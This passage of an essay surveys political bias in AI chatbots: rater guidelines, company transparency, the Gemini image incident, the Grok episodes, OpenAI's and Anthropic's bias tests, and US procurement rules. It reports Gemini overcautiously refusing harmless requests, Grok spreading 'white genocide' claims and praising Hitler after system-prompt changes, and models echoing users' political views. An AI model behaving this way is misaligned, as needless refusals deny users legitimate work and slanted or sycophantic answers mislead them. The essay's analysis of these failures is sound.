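Critics replied that ChatGPT still leaned left on Rozado's quizzes, so either the instruction had failed or the company did not mean it. But a rater can obey the instruction and still produce slanted data. OpenAI also told raters to "avoid taking a position on controversial topics", and somebody has to decide which topics are controversial. If raters regard a question as settled, they will reward answers that take a side on it, without thinking they have favoured a party. The instruction is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI had no written partisan policy, but only weak evidence about whether the resulting model was slanted.

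OpenAI has at least partly kept its promise about public input, one of several it made in the same post. It later reported giving grants to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide, whose views the company compared with its Model Spec, its published behaviour guidelines. The respondents largely agreed with the guidelines, and OpenAI changed some of those they disagreed with.

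OpenAI had also said that it was working to share demographic information about its raters, but Chalkidis (2025) found nothing new about them in the public documentation for GPT-4 and its successors. The paper, *Decoding Alignment*, checked the documentation of six model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen) against ten questions, such as who chose the model's objectives and how the company selected its raters.

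The developers of all six families pursued some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but for half of the families the documents did not state who had chosen these goals. The documents also rarely explained what a model should do when the goals conflict. This is a serious gap with regard to political slant, because some raters may see a true statement about crime or religion as harmful to a group.

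Early papers were more open. In its first study of this kind, Anthropic let raters interpret helpfulness and harmlessness as they saw fit, reported their demographics and released about 160,000 comparisons. No other company in the survey had published its comparisons for these models. Chalkidis suspects secrecy, but also notes that companies now write mostly about new capabilities and that models generate much of the tuning data. Anthropic publishes the constitution that guides its models in this work, a set of written principles based partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

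The documents contained very little about politics. Google wanted neutral answers from Gemini 1.5, including on politics, and OpenAI mentioned "safety training for political persuasion tasks" for GPT-4.5 without explaining it. Chalkidis concluded that some developers assessed political bias but that none seemed to address it meaningfully. Two of the developers published more within weeks of the survey's last update in September 2025.

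### Gemini and Grok

By then Google had publicly explained a slant in one of its products. In February 2024 it suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Gizmodo (2024) reported that the system had drawn Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and had apparently refused to draw white people.

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's account of the cause in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, but had failed to allow for requests where a range makes no sense. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted inaccurate historical pictures or refusals to depict any group.

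This account rules out pretraining as the main cause, which was already implausible because few pictures of Black Vikings exist to learn from. It is unclear from the post which part of the product was at fault. The feature ran on a separate image model, Imagen 2, and Raghavan distinguished the Gemini app from Google's underlying AI models. "Tuning" could mean that Google trained the image model to vary the people it drew, or that the app added words about ethnicity to a user's request before passing it on, which would leave the image model unchanged. Either method could produce the same pictures.

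The incident is still the clearest public case of a developer's own correction creating a slant. It is much weaker evidence that the slant was intended. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the responses had "shown bias" and promised better testing and launch procedures, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024). Testing a few historical prompts before launch would have exposed the problem. The former employees who blamed Google's culture could cite the failure to catch it as evidence, but a rushed launch would explain that failure equally well.

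Elon Musk's company xAI pushed Grok, the chatbot it built into the social network X, in the other political direction. In May 2025 Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation, and started publishing Grok's prompts. In July the published prompt included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI deleted that instruction. The company later blamed a different set of instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering, and said that the underlying model was not the cause.

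If xAI's explanations are right, neither episode involved alignment tuning. Both show that whoever controls the system prompt can change a chatbot's politics quickly and without hiring raters. But the results were crude and did not amount to a consistent conservative slant across ordinary questions.

### The companies' own tests

In October 2025 OpenAI described how it measures political bias. It wrote about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics with five questions each, from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. One question on immigration calls border enforcement racist, for instance, and another calls migration an invasion. GPT-5 then grades each answer between 0 and 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

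- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user did not ask for that
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero. Bias appeared mostly on charged prompts, and charged liberal prompts moved the models further from neutrality than charged conservative ones did. A model that agrees more readily with liberals than with conservatives is politically slanted in practice, even if the cause is a general tendency to agree with users.

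OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, one in ten of those could be biased and the overall rate would still be only 0.01%. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argued that, on a closer reading, the paper differed from what the company's talk of objectivity suggested. Two of the five faults do concern how the model treats the user's opinion, rather than whether its own answers favour one side.

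Anthropic took another approach a month later in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It also disclosed that since early 2024 it has used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers that fit certain written traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, and another is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside progressive views. This is alignment tuning openly aimed at political balance.

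Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make the same kind of request from opposing political sides, such as one asking for a case for Democratic health policy and one for Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two answers match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so a pair would score badly if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points.

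| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic acknowledged that system prompts can appreciably affect these scores, which makes the comparison with GPT-5, tested without one, somewhat unfair. The missing prompt cannot fully explain GPT-5's lower score, however, since Gemini came first without one. Four months after the Hitler posts, Grok 4 treated the two sides about as evenly as its rivals by this measure.

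Using Claude to grade Claude is an obvious weakness, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample as a check. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. They differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. The high agreement is some reassurance against favouritism, but it is weaker evidence of neutrality, because both companies' models lean left in academic tests and could miss the same bias.

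The more basic objection is that each company chose its own definition of bias, wrote the prompts and used its own model as judge. The definitions do lead to different results. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as its least biased model yet, while Anthropic's test ranked it fifth out of six. Two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude on that test, so Anthropic did not obviously design it to win. But its paired prompts could miss bias in a model that writes equally good essays for both sides on request but leans left when asked a plain question. Anthropic wrote that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results.

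One alternative would let people on each side of an issue judge neutrality, instead of the companies or their models. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side of a controversial topic should agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the approval rate should be the same on each side. An answer that 80% of liberals and 40% of conservatives consider fair would fail, while one that 60% of each group consider fair would do better. Stray argues that accuracy alone is not enough, because a writer can mislead people using only true facts. The definition is attractive, partly because outsiders could apply it to any chatbot, but it works less well for factual disputes, where one side may reject any accurate answer as unfair.

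The newest figures have not resolved the disagreement. In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 had scored 99% for even-handedness. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) describes a small outside check by a machine-run news site, which used its own prompts and a judge from another developer. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 passed on 34 to 36 of the 36 pairs. These results are consistent with Anthropic's figure but do little to confirm it, because even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 90%. The site found stronger signs of uneven treatment in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than in the one Claude pair it retested.

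Two months earlier, the Washington Post had asked the leading models contentious political questions and found that they consistently favoured left-leaning arguments, according to KTRH's *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans Left* (2026). Both results could be right, because a model can help each side equally on request and still favour one side's arguments when asked to choose. Models also change every few months. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Engler and Metaxa, 2026) calls for continuous monitoring so that the public can understand and influence how AI affects politics.

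### The US government as a customer

In July 2025, the Executive Office of the President used the Gemini pictures to argue for a federal policy on AI. Its *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which covers accuracy, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means models must not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

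President Trump justifies the order by arguing that the government should not spend public money on models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. Besides the altered historical figures, the order cites a model that refused to produce pictures celebrating the achievements of white people, and another that said users should not "misgender" somebody even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order does not apply to private customers. His argument is reasonable as far as it goes, since any buyer may insist on accurate answers. But the order attributes the historical pictures to a model trained to put DEI ahead of accuracy, a more definite and more damning explanation than Google's.

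The neutrality rule is also narrower than its title suggests. Developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A slant that came from web text, or from raters who had no instructions to favour a side, would not clearly break the rule. A deliberate slant might be acceptable if the company disclosed it.

In December 2025, White House budget director Vought issued guidance titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which told agencies to write the principles into new contracts and update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. It restated the neutrality principle without the reference to DEI. Vendors must supply at least a usage policy, a summary document about the model, user guides and a way to report violations. Agencies may also request system prompts,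 details of content filters and the results of bias tests, for which the guidance suggests paired political prompts as an example. Neither list includes information on who the raters were or what their guidelines contained. In *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), Axios observed that the memo read more like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts.

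In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, released a first draft of a clause to put the principles into contracts. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, that draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model followed the principles, while the June version required them to ensure it. Companies objected that they could not promise this, especially when reselling somebody else's model. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes an industry coalition's comment that such contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The objection seems correct, given how much the companies' own tests disagree.

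GSA largely gave way in the final clause. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that it dropped the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments and called for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term the clause does not define, and to suspend their use at any time. Contractors have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and formal rulemaking is still to come.

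The Pentagon has been less hesitant. In a memo of 20 October, it reminded its purchasing officials that compliance with the order and the guidance is mandatory, and gave them template language to demand and enforce the principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Officials may adapt the templates to each purchase. The order therefore remains in force in late 2026, but the duties it creates vary by agency and contract. Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

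Opponents of the policy fear that it replaces a company's slant with a government's. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) collected reactions to the GSA clause. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but worried that "ideological" could become a label for whatever officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the softened wording still left officials some room to push a political agenda on vendors, though much less than the drafts had.

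The order gives them grounds for concern, since DEI is the only ideology it names and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said DEI was its main target. The disclosure rules are easier to defend than the power to test for undefined ideological content, even for people who share the administration's view of DEI. A published system prompt or test result is useful to readers of any politics, while a later administration could use the testing clause against content that conservatives favour.
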